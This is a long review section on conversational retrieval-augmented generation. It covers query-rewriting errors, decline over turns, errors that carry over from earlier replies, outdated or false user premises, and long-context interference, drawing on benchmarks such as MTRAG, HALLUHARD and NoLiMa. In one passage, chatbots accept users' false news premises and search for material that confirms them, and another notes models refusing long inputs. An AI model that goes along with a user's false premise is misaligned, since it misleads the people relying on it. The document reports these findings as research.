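A rewriter can pick the wrong referent. In a TopiOCQA conversation about Harry Potter, a rewriter put Dumbledore's name into a question that was about Riddle. The rewritten question is well-formed, so the search will probably find passages that match it, but they will be about the wrong person.

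The rewrite can also drop a constraint, as when Elgohary and colleagues' early model left the Cardinals out of its question about Ozzie Smith. *Lost with a Map* (2026) examined why this happens when a model turns a dialogue into a database query. The researchers used signals from inside the model to sort each missing condition into one of three cases. If a user wants a hotel in the north of a city, for example, the model may not be tracking the location at all, may be tracking it but leaning towards the wrong part of the city, or may have the right value and still leave it out of the query. The omissions were spread over several of these causes, so fixing one cause would leave many omissions in place.

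Lupart and colleagues added a final reranking step to make up for such omissions. It raised nDCG@1 from 0.512 to 0.533 but left nDCG@5 at 0.548. If the rewrites had often lost something important, the step should arguably have helped more. But it could only reorder 20 passages that the rewritten query had already found, so it couldn't recover any that the query had missed.

A rewriter may keep the old topic after the user has changed it. Suppose the user in the pricing example next asks "Which countries have data centres?", meaning the company's data centres in general. A rewriter could easily add "for IBM Cloud Object Storage", because that was right one turn earlier. This mistake is hard to spot from the rewrite alone, since both readings make sense.

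Added assumptions are easiest to see in the invented passages. The passage for the pricing question includes three storage classes, Standard, Vault and Cold Vault, that the user had not asked about in that message. These names will help the search if the company still sells those classes, but will make it favour outdated pages if the company has renamed them.

Finally, a rewriter can make a clear question worse. Opening questions are a good test of this because they have no history to resolve. The winning SemEval system slightly raised recall on MTRAG's opening questions overall, from 0.879 to 0.890, but lowered it from 0.873 to 0.857 on the cloud documentation and from 0.861 to 0.854 on the finance posts. Each collection had only about 25 opening questions, so these drops could easily be due to chance.

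Across all the cloud questions, raw messages had a Recall@5 of 0.477, and each of the five kinds of query in the winning system did worse alone, scoring between 0.429 and 0.463. Athanasiou and colleagues write that the rewrite in the documents' vocabulary improved results on all four collections, but in their own figures it scored 0.462 on the cloud questions, below raw messages. Technical questions may depend on exact terms that a rewriter changes or surrounds with other words. Combining the queries and reranking the results raised recall to 0.541.

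*BiCon-Gate* (2026) found a similar problem in fact-checking, where a system decides whether evidence supports or refutes a statement from a dialogue. Rewriting the whole statement gave a macro-F1 score (an average over the possible verdicts) of 56.9, while replacing only pronouns whose meaning was clear from the dialogue gave 61.9. A filter that rejected doubtful rewrites raised these scores to 60.4 and 62.9, respectively. Full rewriting hurt performance most on statements that the evidence refuted. This may be because a fluent rewrite obscures the false detail, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

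None of these studies counts how often all five failures occur in the same set of conversations. *Lost with a Map* comes closest, but it counts only dropped constraints. So it is unclear whether developers should worry more about rewriters that change the query too little or too much.

### Later turns and changes of topic

MTRAG compares first turns with all later turns as one group, which leaves open whether retrieval keeps declining as a conversation continues. Athanasiou and colleagues report figures that help answer this. They give separate scores for "standalone" and "non-standalone" questions, but these labels evidently separate first turns from later ones. They class 87% of MTRAG's questions as non-standalone, which is exactly the share that come after the first turn, and their standalone scores are identical to their first-turn scores.

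Read that way, the winning system's Recall@5 was 0.890 at the first turn, 0.564 over all later turns, and 0.540 from turn 6 onwards. At least 40% of MTRAG's later questions come from turn 6 onwards, so turns 2 to 5 must have averaged roughly 0.58. Nearly all of the decline therefore happens between the first question and the next few, which looks much more like a difference between opening and follow-up questions than an error that grows with every turn.

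It also helps explain why Lupart and colleagues found no clear decline in retrieval with depth. The SemEval test questions came almost entirely from later turns, where retrieval declined little further. Meng and Ilvovsky, using the same test, report that their worst results clustered after the fifth turn, and they conclude that rewriting gets harder as the history grows. They don't give a failure rate for each turn, so the cluster may partly reflect how many of the questions came from later turns.

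Changes of topic may matter more than depth. *Adaptive Query Rewriting* (2024) counted topic shifts in 672 (29%) of the 2,309 TopiOCQA test questions that followed an opening question. The researchers trained a rewriter by rewarding queries that retrieved passages that made the correct answer more probable. It performed better on topic shifts than a rewriter trained only to imitate examples and one rewarded for finding passages that shared words with the answer. The researchers counted a shift whenever the correct passage differed from the previous turn's, so some shifts may be small steps within a subject.

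Users also go back to old topics. *Learning to Relate to Previous Turns in Conversational Search* (2023) uses TopiOCQA's labels to distinguish a move to a new topic from a return to an earlier one, so that a system can learn which earlier questions are still relevant. A system that keeps only recent messages has difficulty with returns. The four to six most recent messages were enough for the average MTRAG question, but they may not be enough when a user occasionally returns at turn 12 to something from turn 2.

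### What perfect rewriting would recover

Researchers can use human rewrites to estimate how much of the loss comes from the query. Taken at face value, the CAsT 2019 entries that used them suggest that perfect rewriting would remove most of the loss in those conversations.

*SCAI-QReCC Shared Task on Conversational Question Answering* (2022) gives a more direct comparison because the same competition scored systems with both kinds of question. Automatic rewriting beat leaving the questions unchanged, but human rewrites put the first relevant passage considerably higher in the results. Automatic rewriters were much weaker then than they are now, so this gap has probably narrowed.

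Handa and Azad's design allows an estimate of how much query rewriting could help, without a human rewriter. At the last turn, a perfect rewriter would reconstruct the original question. Searching with that full question found 56.7% of the supporting passages, 13.5 points more than searching with the latest message and 5.4 more than searching with the joined messages. HippoRAG's slightly higher recall with joined clues suggests that a different wording could do even better. But the systems gave worse answers in the piecemeal conversations even when they had retrieved all the evidence, so a better query would leave much of the problem unsolved.

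No one has published a test of human rewrites on MTRAG. Athanasiou and colleagues' figures imply a recall gap of 0.44 between first and later turns when raw messages are used as search queries. Their full system reduced the gap by about a quarter, to 0.33, partly through reranking. A perfect rewriter might do somewhat better, but probably not by much, because unresolved references explain so little of the gap.

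The estimates probably differ so widely because the benchmarks give first turns different advantages. In MTRAG, the follow-up questions as a set would be harder than the prepared opening questions even if every follow-up were rewritten perfectly.

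## Tests of carried-over mistakes and outdated premises

If a system wrongly names Steve Jobs as Apple's current CEO and the user therefore asks where Jobs was born, even a perfect rewriter can't help. False premises like this can come from the system's own mistakes, from details the user gave earlier and has since changed, or from false statements made by the user or taken from a retrieved page. Most of the experiments concern the system's own mistakes.

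### Correct history and the model's own history

In the oldest tests, a model answers the same prepared questions twice, once with the reference answers to earlier questions in its history (a gold history) and once with its own answers (a predicted history). The difference between the two scores is supposed to show how much the model's mistakes damage its later answers.

Mandya, O'Neill and colleagues (2020), in *Do not let the history haunt you*, tested a model on CoQA, a dataset of conversations about short passages. The model read the passage along with the last two questions and answers. Its F1 was 76.0 when those earlier answers were the gold answers and 71.6 when they were its own. F1 dropped on all five kinds of text they tested, with drops ranging from 3.3 points on Wikipedia passages to 5.2 on news.

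One of their examples shows how an error spreads. In a children's story, a girl is scared and thinks of turning back, while her dog is very interested in something ahead. The model got one question about the story wrong. When the correct answer replaced this mistake in the conversation history, the model answered the next question correctly: "was acting very interested". When the mistake stayed in the history, it answered "was thinking of turning back", which describes the girl, not the dog.

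*Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) compared four models on QuAC, the student-and-teacher dataset. The best model, ExCorD, fell from an F1 of 67.7 with gold answers in the conversation history to 61.2 with its own answers in the history. GraphFlow, which explicitly models how turns depend on one another, fell much further, from 64.9 to 49.6.

Some of that loss is artificial, because the prepared questions were written to follow the correct answers. In one conversation, the student asks for the first song by the band Frenzal Rhomb, the teacher names it, and the student asks "How did it fare?" If the model says it can't answer the first question, the "it" in the next one no longer refers to anything. Li and colleagues checked 100 conversations with ExCorD and found that 23% of the questions had become invalid. In 44% of these, a pronoun or phrase had lost its referent.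 Another 39% no longer fitted the conversation, and the remaining 17% now had a different correct answer. Over a third of the lost referents occurred after the model had given a different but correct answer to an open question, such as whether anything else was interesting.

To test how much lost referents mattered, Li and colleagues automatically detected the affected questions and put the missing names back. ExCorD's score rose only from 61.2 to 61.9, and none of the other three models gained more than 0.1 points. The detector caught 72% of such questions, so lost referents probably explain little of the decline. The model's mistakes may explain more of it. But a correct earlier answer may also hint at which part of the passage the conversation has reached, and that hint is lost when the history contains the model's predicted answers instead.

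They also had people talk to the models, which produced 1,446 conversations with 15,059 questions and answers. Each person asked 8 to 12 questions without seeing the passage, then read it and marked the answers, and two more people checked the marks. The resulting ranking differed from the one based on gold history:

| Model | F1, gold history | F1, own history | Correct in live conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
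| BERT | 63.2 | 54.6 | 82.6% |
| GraphFlow | 64.9 | 49.6 | 81.0% |
| HAM | 65.4 | 57.2 | 87.8% |
| ExCorD | 67.7 | 61.2 | 87.9% |

GraphFlow beat BERT when given the gold history but did slightly worse than BERT with real people, and ExCorD's lead over HAM also disappeared there. The live percentages are all higher because people accept correct answers that use different words, so only the models' ranking can be compared across columns.

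Both kinds of history distort the results. A gold history replaces every earlier reply with a correct one, so the model's mistakes never carry over. A predicted history keeps the mistakes but also keeps the scripted questions, so the user may ask about a song that the system never named. A real user would have asked something else, which might have been easier or harder. Live conversations solve both problems, but each model then gets different questions, which may explain a difference in score. The people in this study asked more open questions and more unanswerable ones than the original students had, partly because the models' mistakes had interrupted the conversation.

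These results are dated because they come from small models that were trained on gold histories and copied their answers from a passage chosen in advance. The methodological problem remains, since MTRAG also uses gold histories. Using a language model to write the user's questions is cheaper than using live users. *RAG-DIVE* (2026) tests retrieval systems this way, on generated conversations of five and seven turns.

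### Unsupported claims over three turns

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) also used a language model as the user, and tested much newer systems. The benchmark has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. The simulated user reads the conversation, including the tested model's replies, and writes two follow-ups. Each conversation therefore has three turns, and the tested model's mistakes stay in the conversation's history.

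Outside programming, every message includes an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim. An automatic judge then takes five claims from each reply, looks up the cited sources, reads them in full where it can, and checks whether each source exists as described and supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as hallucinated. On about 120 claims, the judge agreed with two human annotators 97% of the time about whether the reference was right and 88% of the time about whether it supported the claim.

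The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still had a hallucination rate of 30.2% averaged over the four subjects, compared with 60.0% without search. GPT-5.2 in thinking mode had rates of 38.2% with search and 53.8% without. Search mainly improved the references. On research questions, it cut Opus's share of wrong references from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of Opus's claims still went beyond the source. Fan and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, often about little-known papers, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday use.

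In the three subjects that required citations, the rate rose from turn to turn. Fan and colleagues think the models were building on their own earlier mistakes. As evidence, they counted how many of the wrong references from the first turn came back later. The share ranged from just under 4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner to 20% for GPT-5.2. Across the seven models counted, 137 of 1,860 wrong references reappeared, or about 7%.

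That is fairly weak support for the explanation. All seven models worked without web search, and the count covers only research questions, so it doesn't show what happens when a system searches again at each turn. More than nine in ten wrong references did not come back, although a false claim can survive without its reference, so 7% may be an underestimate. Harder follow-up questions are another possible explanation. In the legal conversations, for example, the simulated user had instructions to be specific and ask about precedents, cases or principles, and a separate experiment by the same team found that models invent more when asked about obscure facts. Asking the same follow-ups after a corrected first reply would separate the two explanations.

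In programming, by contrast, later replies had fewer hallucinations. Fan and colleagues explain that these conversations start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function or handling one special case, which leaves less room for invention. The scoring probably helped too. The judge marks a whole code reply as hallucinated if it contains a single invented package, import or function call, so a short fix has fewer chances to fail than a complete program.

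### Planting a mistake and following it

To show that an earlier mistake causes a later one, a researcher has to change the history while keeping the rest of the conversation the same. Sinha and colleagues did this in their running-total task by writing the earlier replies themselves, with a chosen share of wrong totals, and measuring accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, so an earlier mistake didn't automatically make later turns wrong.

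When the history contained no errors, the largest models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were still almost perfectly accurate at turn 100. The accuracy of smaller models had declined, which must be due to the length of the history. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors grew, including in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a language model learns to continue text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake.

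Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Since most leading assistants now reason before they answer, the older results could overstate the problem. But ignoring old replies is easier in arithmetic than in a conversation about documents. If a system drops its retrieved passages after each turn, as in Handa and Azad's scheme, the earlier reply may be the only record of what the documents contained.

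Reasoning about a mistake doesn't always remove its effect, either. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models a faulty draft solution to the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, and looked only at the runs in which the model correctly judged the draft to be wrong. In those runs, Nemotron models partly recovered and sometimes did better than with no draft, but GPT-OSS-20B still did far worse than without one.

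Models also tend to repeat the particular mistake they have seen. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open-weight models answered a hard multiple-choice science test after wrong answers had appeared in the conversation. More than 75% of their wrong choices matched one of those answers. With four options, a random wrong choice would match a single earlier mistake only a third of the time. The models became more confident after seeing an answer, whether or not it was right.

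These experiments deliberately fill the history with mistakes. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead tested how much harm ordinary replies do. It took finished SHARDED conversations, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last answer again. The five models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and none of the tasks involved retrieval.

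Removing the models' own replies raised the average score only from 55.0 to 57.7. The same models had lost about 18.6 points on average between FULL and SHARDED, so the removal recovered roughly a seventh of the loss. The average changed little because large gains and losses partly offset each other. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, 303 of 595 failed conversations succeeded once the replies were removed, but 195 of 1,329 successful ones failed. Scores rose by 22 points on tool-calling tasks but fell by 13 on programming tasks, presumably because the deleted replies contained useful drafts. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 15 points lower without its own replies.

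The researchers also replaced single replies in 237 conversations where splitting up the task had clearly hurt performance. In 64% of them, replacing one particular reply improved the final score, and that reply's distance from the end hardly mattered. Some of these improvements were luck. When the researchers repeated 60 of the most effective replacements twice more, only 43 gave the same kind of result each time. But in a check on 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, replacing a reply led to scores 8.5 points higher than rerunning the conversation did.

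This casts doubt on the much larger share of errors that *Breaking Contextual Inertia* attributes to earlier replies. GPT-4o classified those errors by reading the conversations, and an error that looks like a continuation of an earlier one might have happened anyway. ThReadMed-QA also suggests a smaller share, since most of the decline it measured remained when the history contained physicians' answers. A model's earlier replies clearly can cause later errors, but on average they seem to account for a modest part of the decline.

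To study how long a mistake lasts, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, planted one false statement at turn 3 of a 15-turn conversation and followed it for the remaining 12 turns. They tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo3-7B, each with a memory that stored information from earlier turns. The planted errors were about things like the user's preferences, plans and routines, not facts from documents.

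An error in a reply can reach later turns through the system's memory or through the user, who may base the next question on it. Xiao and colleagues separated these routes by running each conversation four times, with the error in the memory, the next question, both or neither. With the error in both, the next reply contained it more often than with the error in neither, by 58 percentage points for Qwen and 64 for OLMo. After twelve turns, the differences had fallen to 4 and 7 points.

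The replies may have stopped mentioning the error because the conversation had moved on, rather than because the system had recovered. The researchers could often still bring the error out by asking about the planted fact directly. Errors that entered through the memory generally lasted longer than those that entered through the user's question.

Whether the error persisted depended heavily on the type of memory. In one version, the model rewrote a summary after each turn, and the error gradually disappeared from it. The other version stored every exchange as a separate entry and fetched the three most relevant ones, and the false entry stayed in storage throughout. An assistant that searches its old conversations this way is a retrieval system whose documents include its own past mistakes. Xiao and colleagues kept only the cases in which the error had reached the memory, about five in six,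 so their results show how an error persists but not how often one gets stored.

### When the user changes a detail

A premise can also become outdated without anybody making a mistake. Suppose the employee asking about days of leave first says "I work in France" and two turns later says "sorry, I moved to Germany in May". The history still contains the word "France" and a reply about French policy.

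Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) built conversations of this kind backwards from single-turn questions in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*. By the last turn, the user's request always matches the original question, so the known answer can still be used for scoring. For the earlier turns, a language model invents details that the user later corrects, such as changing the location of a restaurant search from New York to Brooklyn. It also invents related tasks for the user to start with. In the main test, which has up to seven turns, the user reveals two details late, revises two and switches tasks twice.

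One of their four sets of questions involves retrieval. BrowseComp+ contains difficult questions that a model answers by repeatedly searching a fixed collection of documents. All nine models did worse when the request changed along the way:

| BrowseComp+ accuracy (%) | Question in one message | Changing request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 65 | 57 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 55 | 52 |
| GPT 5.2 | 53 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 40 |
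| Grok 4.20 | 50 | 33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 49 | 34 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 44 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 36 | 15 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 17 | 5 |

The average loss is 11.6 points. With only 100 questions, each score has a standard error of up to 5 points, so the 3-point losses of Kimi K2.6 and GPT 5.2 may be noise, but DeepSeek's 21-point loss is too large to be noise.

These figures don't show that the models were relying on outdated details, because the test combines three kinds of change. For two models, Tack and colleagues also tested the changes separately:

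| BrowseComp+ accuracy (%) | GPT 5.1 | GPT 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Question in one message | 49 | 65 |
| Details revealed gradually | 45 | 46 |
| Details revised | 47 | 61 |
| Task switched | 45 | 62 |
| Details revised and task switched | 33 | 54 |
| All three | 34 | 57 |

When the user revised details, GPT 5.1 scored only 2 points lower and GPT 5.5 only 4, which is within the noise. GPT 5.5's score fell most when the user merely revealed details gradually, as in Laban and colleagues' original experiment. Oddly, it scored 11 points higher with all three kinds of change than with gradual revealing alone. Longer conversations allow more searches, up to 50 per turn, which may have helped, but the small number of questions is at least as likely a reason. Tack and colleagues conclude that models generally do worse as the changes become more varied. Their search results support this for GPT 5.1,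 but hardly for GPT 5.5.

Models also seem able to tell what the user currently wants after a correction. Tack and colleagues gave GPT 5.1 conversations about arithmetic problems and asked it to state the user's current request at the end of each turn. It was right 98% of the time in conversations with one revised detail and 96% with two. It did worse when the user switched tasks, at 89% and 82%.

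*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* tests revisions more carefully with Intent-Eval, a benchmark of 414 tasks in mathematics, programming, database queries and tool use, again without document retrieval. In one example, the user is working out the cost of four bags, then suggests changing the number to two. The user either accepts the change, which lowers the correct answer from $300 to $150, or rejects it, which leaves it at $300. In another version, the user spends the same number of messages clarifying the original detail without suggesting a change.

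The researchers also put each proposal and decision into a single message, to see whether the turns matter. The averages over eight models were:

| Accuracy (%) | Everything in one message | Spread over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| No change suggested | 91.7 | 55.4 |
| Clarification only | not tested | 51.0 |
| Change suggested and accepted | 85.1 | 49.9 |
| Change suggested and rejected | 84.2 | 47.4 |

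The revised tasks were not noticeably harder in themselves. When a single message stated the new version directly, without the proposal, accuracy was 90.9%.

An accepted change lowered accuracy by 5.6 points in a conversation and by 5.7 points within a single message, so old and new details side by side confuse models even without turns between them. In the conversations, most of the drop came from the extra discussion, since clarifying messages alone lowered accuracy by 4.4 points and an accepted change lowered it by only 1.1 more. All of these effects are small compared with the 36-point drop from spreading the task over several turns.

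Rejected changes did more harm than accepted ones, although a rejected change leaves the task as it was. One reason could be that the rejected value appears in the history after the correct one. The researchers examined conversations that went wrong only after a change had come up. The rejected value appeared in 60% of the new errors after a rejection, and the replaced value appeared in 31% of the new errors after an acceptance. They interpret this as models treating everything the user has mentioned as still in force. This explanation fits the rejections better than the acceptances, since most of the new errors after an acceptance did not contain the old value.

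Repetition lowered accuracy further. In tests with four models, four rounds of clarification lowered it by 8 points, and four rounds of suggesting and rejecting a change lowered it by 21. Few users change their minds that often about one detail, but some planning conversations probably come close. Four rounds of clarifying messages after a decision lowered accuracy by about a further 3 points, so it didn't recover as the discussion continued.

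The size of the effect depends on the model. Averaged over the four subjects, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 63.5% with no change, 60.1% after accepted changes and 54.3% after rejected ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 61.5%, 62.5% and 58.6%, so accepted changes evidently don't have to lower the score.

In a retrieval system, an outdated detail can also harm the search results before the model starts to write. If the system joins all the user's messages into one query, the query about leave contains both "France" and "Germany", and the search may well return the French policy. A rewriter that keeps the wrong country would make that almost certain. Intent-Eval can't detect this failure. Tack and colleagues scored only the final answers, so their figures don't show whether the queries or the answers went wrong.

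### False statements and fresh evidence

Users also bring in beliefs that were never true, and searching the web often fails to correct them because the search starts from the false belief. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) asked each of several chatbots 100 questions containing a false detail about the news. Gemini 3 Pro, the best at detecting the falsehoods, accepted 20% of them, and GPT-5 accepted 64%. The researchers describe chatbots taking the user's version of events as given, searching for material consistent with it, and building an answer from that material.

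In that test, the false detail was in the question itself. A false detail from several turns earlier could be harder to catch, because the latest message may refer to it only indirectly. When a rewriter turns that message into a standalone question, it writes the false detail into the query as fact.

*FPCO-Dialog* (2026) tests false premises late in a conversation (turns 4 to 10), but the conversations are about images. None of these studies combines a user's false statement, several turns and document search. The best available evidence on that combination comes from experiments that give a model new information after it has made a mistake.

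*Not One Belief* (2026) looked at short factual questions that a model had answered wrongly both times it was asked. Evidence corrected these errors only when it contained the right answer word for word; passages that required the model to infer the answer did not help. A retrieved page may therefore fail to correct an error even if it is relevant and refutes the earlier claim. Even when a correction succeeds, the model may have copied the answer from the passage without detecting the contradiction with its earlier answer.

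Other evidence in a system's memory can also protect it from mistakes. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted errors in the conversation records of an assistant that handles text and images. A distorted record raised the rate of wrong answers by 68 percentage points when nothing else in the memory was relevant to the question, but by only 10 points when other records or saved images still supported the right answer. Adding an irrelevant record left the rate of wrong answers at 8%.

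The same experiment shows why such errors are hard to notice. In 97% of the wrong answers that followed a distortion, the assistant cited the false record, so anyone checking those answers against their sources would have found them well supported.

When a search fails to correct an earlier mistake, the search may not have returned the right page, or the model may have received the page and kept its old answer. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) uses a design that can distinguish these cases. It puts a model's own earlier wrong answer into the conversation, lets the model search, and separately changes the list of results and the text the model receives. If the model corrects its answer when given the right page directly, the search was at fault, but if it keeps the wrong answer, a better retriever won't help.

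If only the system's reply stays in the history, a false statement from an early retrieved page is much like the system's own mistake, because the system cannot check the claim's source in later turns. A new search can correct it only if the query retrieves a page that states the truth. The query about Steve Jobs's birthplace would return pages about his childhood in California, and few of those would mention who runs Apple today.

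## Tests of long and cluttered histories

The model has more text to read at each turn, even if every query is good and every earlier answer was right. Some of that text is irrelevant, some resembles the evidence without answering the question, and some may be out of date. Researchers separate these problems by varying one at a time. In most of their experiments, the model answers a single question about a long text, so the relevance of the results to a conversation depends on how much text the conversation produces.

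### How much text eight turns produce

Suppose a system retrieves five passages of 512 tokens at every turn, which makes 2,560 tokens. Suppose also that a user message has 20 tokens and a reply has 250. If the system discards the passages after each turn, only the messages and replies pile up, and the model's input at turn $t$ is

$$L_t = 2{,}580 + 270\,(t-1).$$

If the system keeps the passages, each earlier turn adds another 2,560 tokens:

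$$L_t = 2{,}580 + 2{,}830\,(t-1).$$

| Input in tokens | Turn 1 | Turn 8 | Turn 20 | Turn 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages discarded | 2,580 | 4,470 | 7,710 | 13,110 |
| Passages kept | 2,580 | 22,390 | 56,350 | 112,950 |

Handa and Azad's scheme discards the passages it retrieves. A system that does this reads less than twice as much text at turn 8 as at turn 1, so experiments with hundreds of thousands of tokens are almost irrelevant to it. A system that keeps its passages reads nearly nine times as much at turn 8 as at turn 1, but doesn't pass 100,000 tokens until turn 36.

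Assistants that search repeatedly build up long histories in far fewer turns. Tack and colleagues allowed up to 50 searches per turn. If each search returned five new 512-token passages, a single turn could add 128,000 tokens.

### Where the evidence sits

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and 10 to 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer. The models did best when that passage came first or last. When it was in the middle of 20 or 30 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo could do worse than with no passages at all. If passages from earlier turns of a conversation stay in the input, the evidence from turn 4 would be in the middle by turn 8.

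Newer models seem less sensitive to position, at least on easy tasks. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, by hiding one sentence in a long text and asking about it. Moving the sentence between 11 positions made no notable difference. Position did matter in another test, where the models had to copy up to 10,000 repetitions of a word with one different word among them. They put the different word in the right place most often when it came near the beginning.

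Laban and colleagues found a similar pattern across the turns of a conversation: models cited documents from the first and last turns most and neglected those in between. In their summary task, the user supplied new documents at each turn, and the model wrote a new summary with citations. At turn 2, 48% of citations went to the first turn's documents and 49% to the second's. By turn 8, 20% went to the newest documents and only 8% each to those from turns 2 and 3. An even spread would have given each turn about 12%.

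These figures are averages over 15 models, and the stronger models neglected the middle turns less. Position may not be the only cause. By turn 8 the model has written seven summaries and may reuse citations from the early ones, and the user has just asked it to include the newest documents. Giving the model all eight batches of documents in one message, in the same order, would show whether the neglect depends on spreading the documents over several turns. Laban and colleagues also ran the task in that form, but their citation analysis covers only the SHARDED conversations.

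Citation counts also don't show whether the summaries got worse. A model that cites turn 3 less often may have left out something important, or it may have found the same point in a later document.

### Length when the model can find the evidence

A long text could lower a model's score because the model fails to find the evidence, or because it finds the evidence but reasons badly. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out the first cause in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between the facts at the beginning and the question at the end. They compare this setup to a chat in which the user asks about something from much earlier.

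In a separate run, the models had to recite the facts and the question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B recited them perfectly for 970 of 1,000 problems from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but its accuracy on the same problems was 24.2% lower than without the essays. On a task that required only adding three numbers from a list of 50, it lost more than half of its accuracy within the first 7,000 tokens.

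The models also did worse when the filler contained no information. In one problem, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, a model copied these conditions correctly and calculated that x2 was 100. Its output then stated that the value of x2 was unknown and the question couldn't be answered.

In a stricter version, Du and colleagues masked the filler so that the model couldn't read it at all. Accuracy still fell, by this many percentage points:

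| Points lost with masked filler | Llama, 3,750 tokens | Llama, 15,000 | Llama, 30,000 | Mistral, 3,750 tokens | Mistral, 15,000 | Mistral, 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 11.0 | 24.0 | 50.0 | 5.0 | 19.0 | 34.0 |
| Arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | 1.7 | 4.3 | 19.6 | 2.1 | 8.2 | 15.1 |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 11.3 | 15.5 | 21.1 | 4.7 | 11.0 | 11.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 5.5 | 16.5 | 50.0 | 7.3 | 10.4 | 7.9 |

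Taken at face value, this suggests that reliability could suffer even in an eight-turn conversation. By turn 8, a system that keeps its retrieved passages has added nearly 20,000 tokens, while one that discards them has added about 1,900.

But masked filler can affect the answer only by moving the facts further from the question, so this version tests distance. Du and colleagues controlled for distance in another experiment by putting the spaces before the facts, which left the facts next to the question. Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17. However, the models could read the spaces in that experiment, and tens of thousands of spaces are strange input. Neither version completely isolates the effect of length, though failure to find the facts is unlikely to explain either result.

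Larger models performed much better. With 30,000 spaces between the facts and the question, GPT-4o still added the numbers perfectly and lost 1.0 point on MMLU, 3.1 on programming and 7.0 on arithmetic. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on arithmetic. Claude appears to be an exception, because its MMLU score fell from 82.2 to 14.6. Guessing among four options would give about 25, so Claude was probably failing to answer in the expected form rather than reasoning badly. Du and colleagues didn't test whether these three models could recite the facts, because the models sometimes refused when inputs were long.

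The experiment shows that surrounding text can make a model worse at using the right evidence in its input. However, all five models are now old, and the size of the loss in two small models from 2024 is a poor guide to the loss in current assistants.

### Evidence worded differently from the question

A sentence in a long text is easy to find if it repeats the words of the question. *NoLiMa* (2025) tests models without that overlap. In one example, the text says that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question is which character has been to Helsinki. To answer, the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts and 69.7% on texts of 32,000 tokens.

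*NoLiMa* also tests whether position explains the decline, by keeping the sentence within the last 2,000 tokens at every text length. On questions that needed an extra step of inference, scores still fell as the text grew, so the sentence's position can't have been the main cause.

Small models struggle with such questions at much shorter lengths. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7% on this test at 4,000 tokens and 17.2% at 32,000, while Qwen3-4B fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. On a more ordinary question-answering test, where the model also had to find the right document among others, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell only from 86.4% to 77.0% over the same range. Length evidently does more harm when the model has to work out which sentence is relevant.

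Chroma objects that 72.4% of *NoLiMa*'s questions require outside knowledge, so the benchmark tests that knowledge as well as the ability to match different wording. In Chroma's own test, eight hidden sentences answered the same question, in wording that ranged from very similar to the question's to quite different. The better models found all eight in short texts. As the texts grew, scores fell faster for the sentences whose wording was less like the question's. Since the question and the hidden sentence stayed the same at every length, the extra text must have caused the decline.

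The results of *NoLiMa* and of Du and colleagues are compatible, though they may seem to disagree about whether the problem is finding the evidence or using it. Du and colleagues deliberately put the facts where they were easiest to find, so their result means that some loss remains after finding is solved. Finding could still be the larger problem in most long texts. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), which extends *NoLiMa* to texts of 10,000 to 1 million characters (very roughly 2,500 to 250,000 tokens), attributes the problem to finding the evidence. It also tests grounding, because it requires the model to cite the sentence it used.

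In a RAG conversation, the retriever has already done part of the work of finding the evidence. If the current search succeeds, the evidence is among five new passages near the end of the input. A question is harder to answer when it depends on a passage from several turns earlier and uses words that neither the user nor the passage used at the time.

### Leftover and outdated passages

The old passages in a history were usually retrieved for related questions, so they tend to cover the same subject and use the same words as the new evidence.

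Chroma tested this kind of interference by asking for the best writing advice the user had received from a college classmate. The text contained the answer, which was to write every week, along with up to four similar sentences that did not answer the question. The four sentences gave a professor's advice, the classmate's worst advice, a high school classmate's advice, and advice that the user had since stopped believing in. Adding one of them lowered accuracy, and adding all four lowered it further. These sentences lowered accuracy more in longer texts.

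When unsure, Claude models tended to say they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. An accuracy score counts both equally as failures, although a user may be able to recover from the first by asking again. Chroma makes search software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs work badly, but it published its code and the test is easy to repeat.

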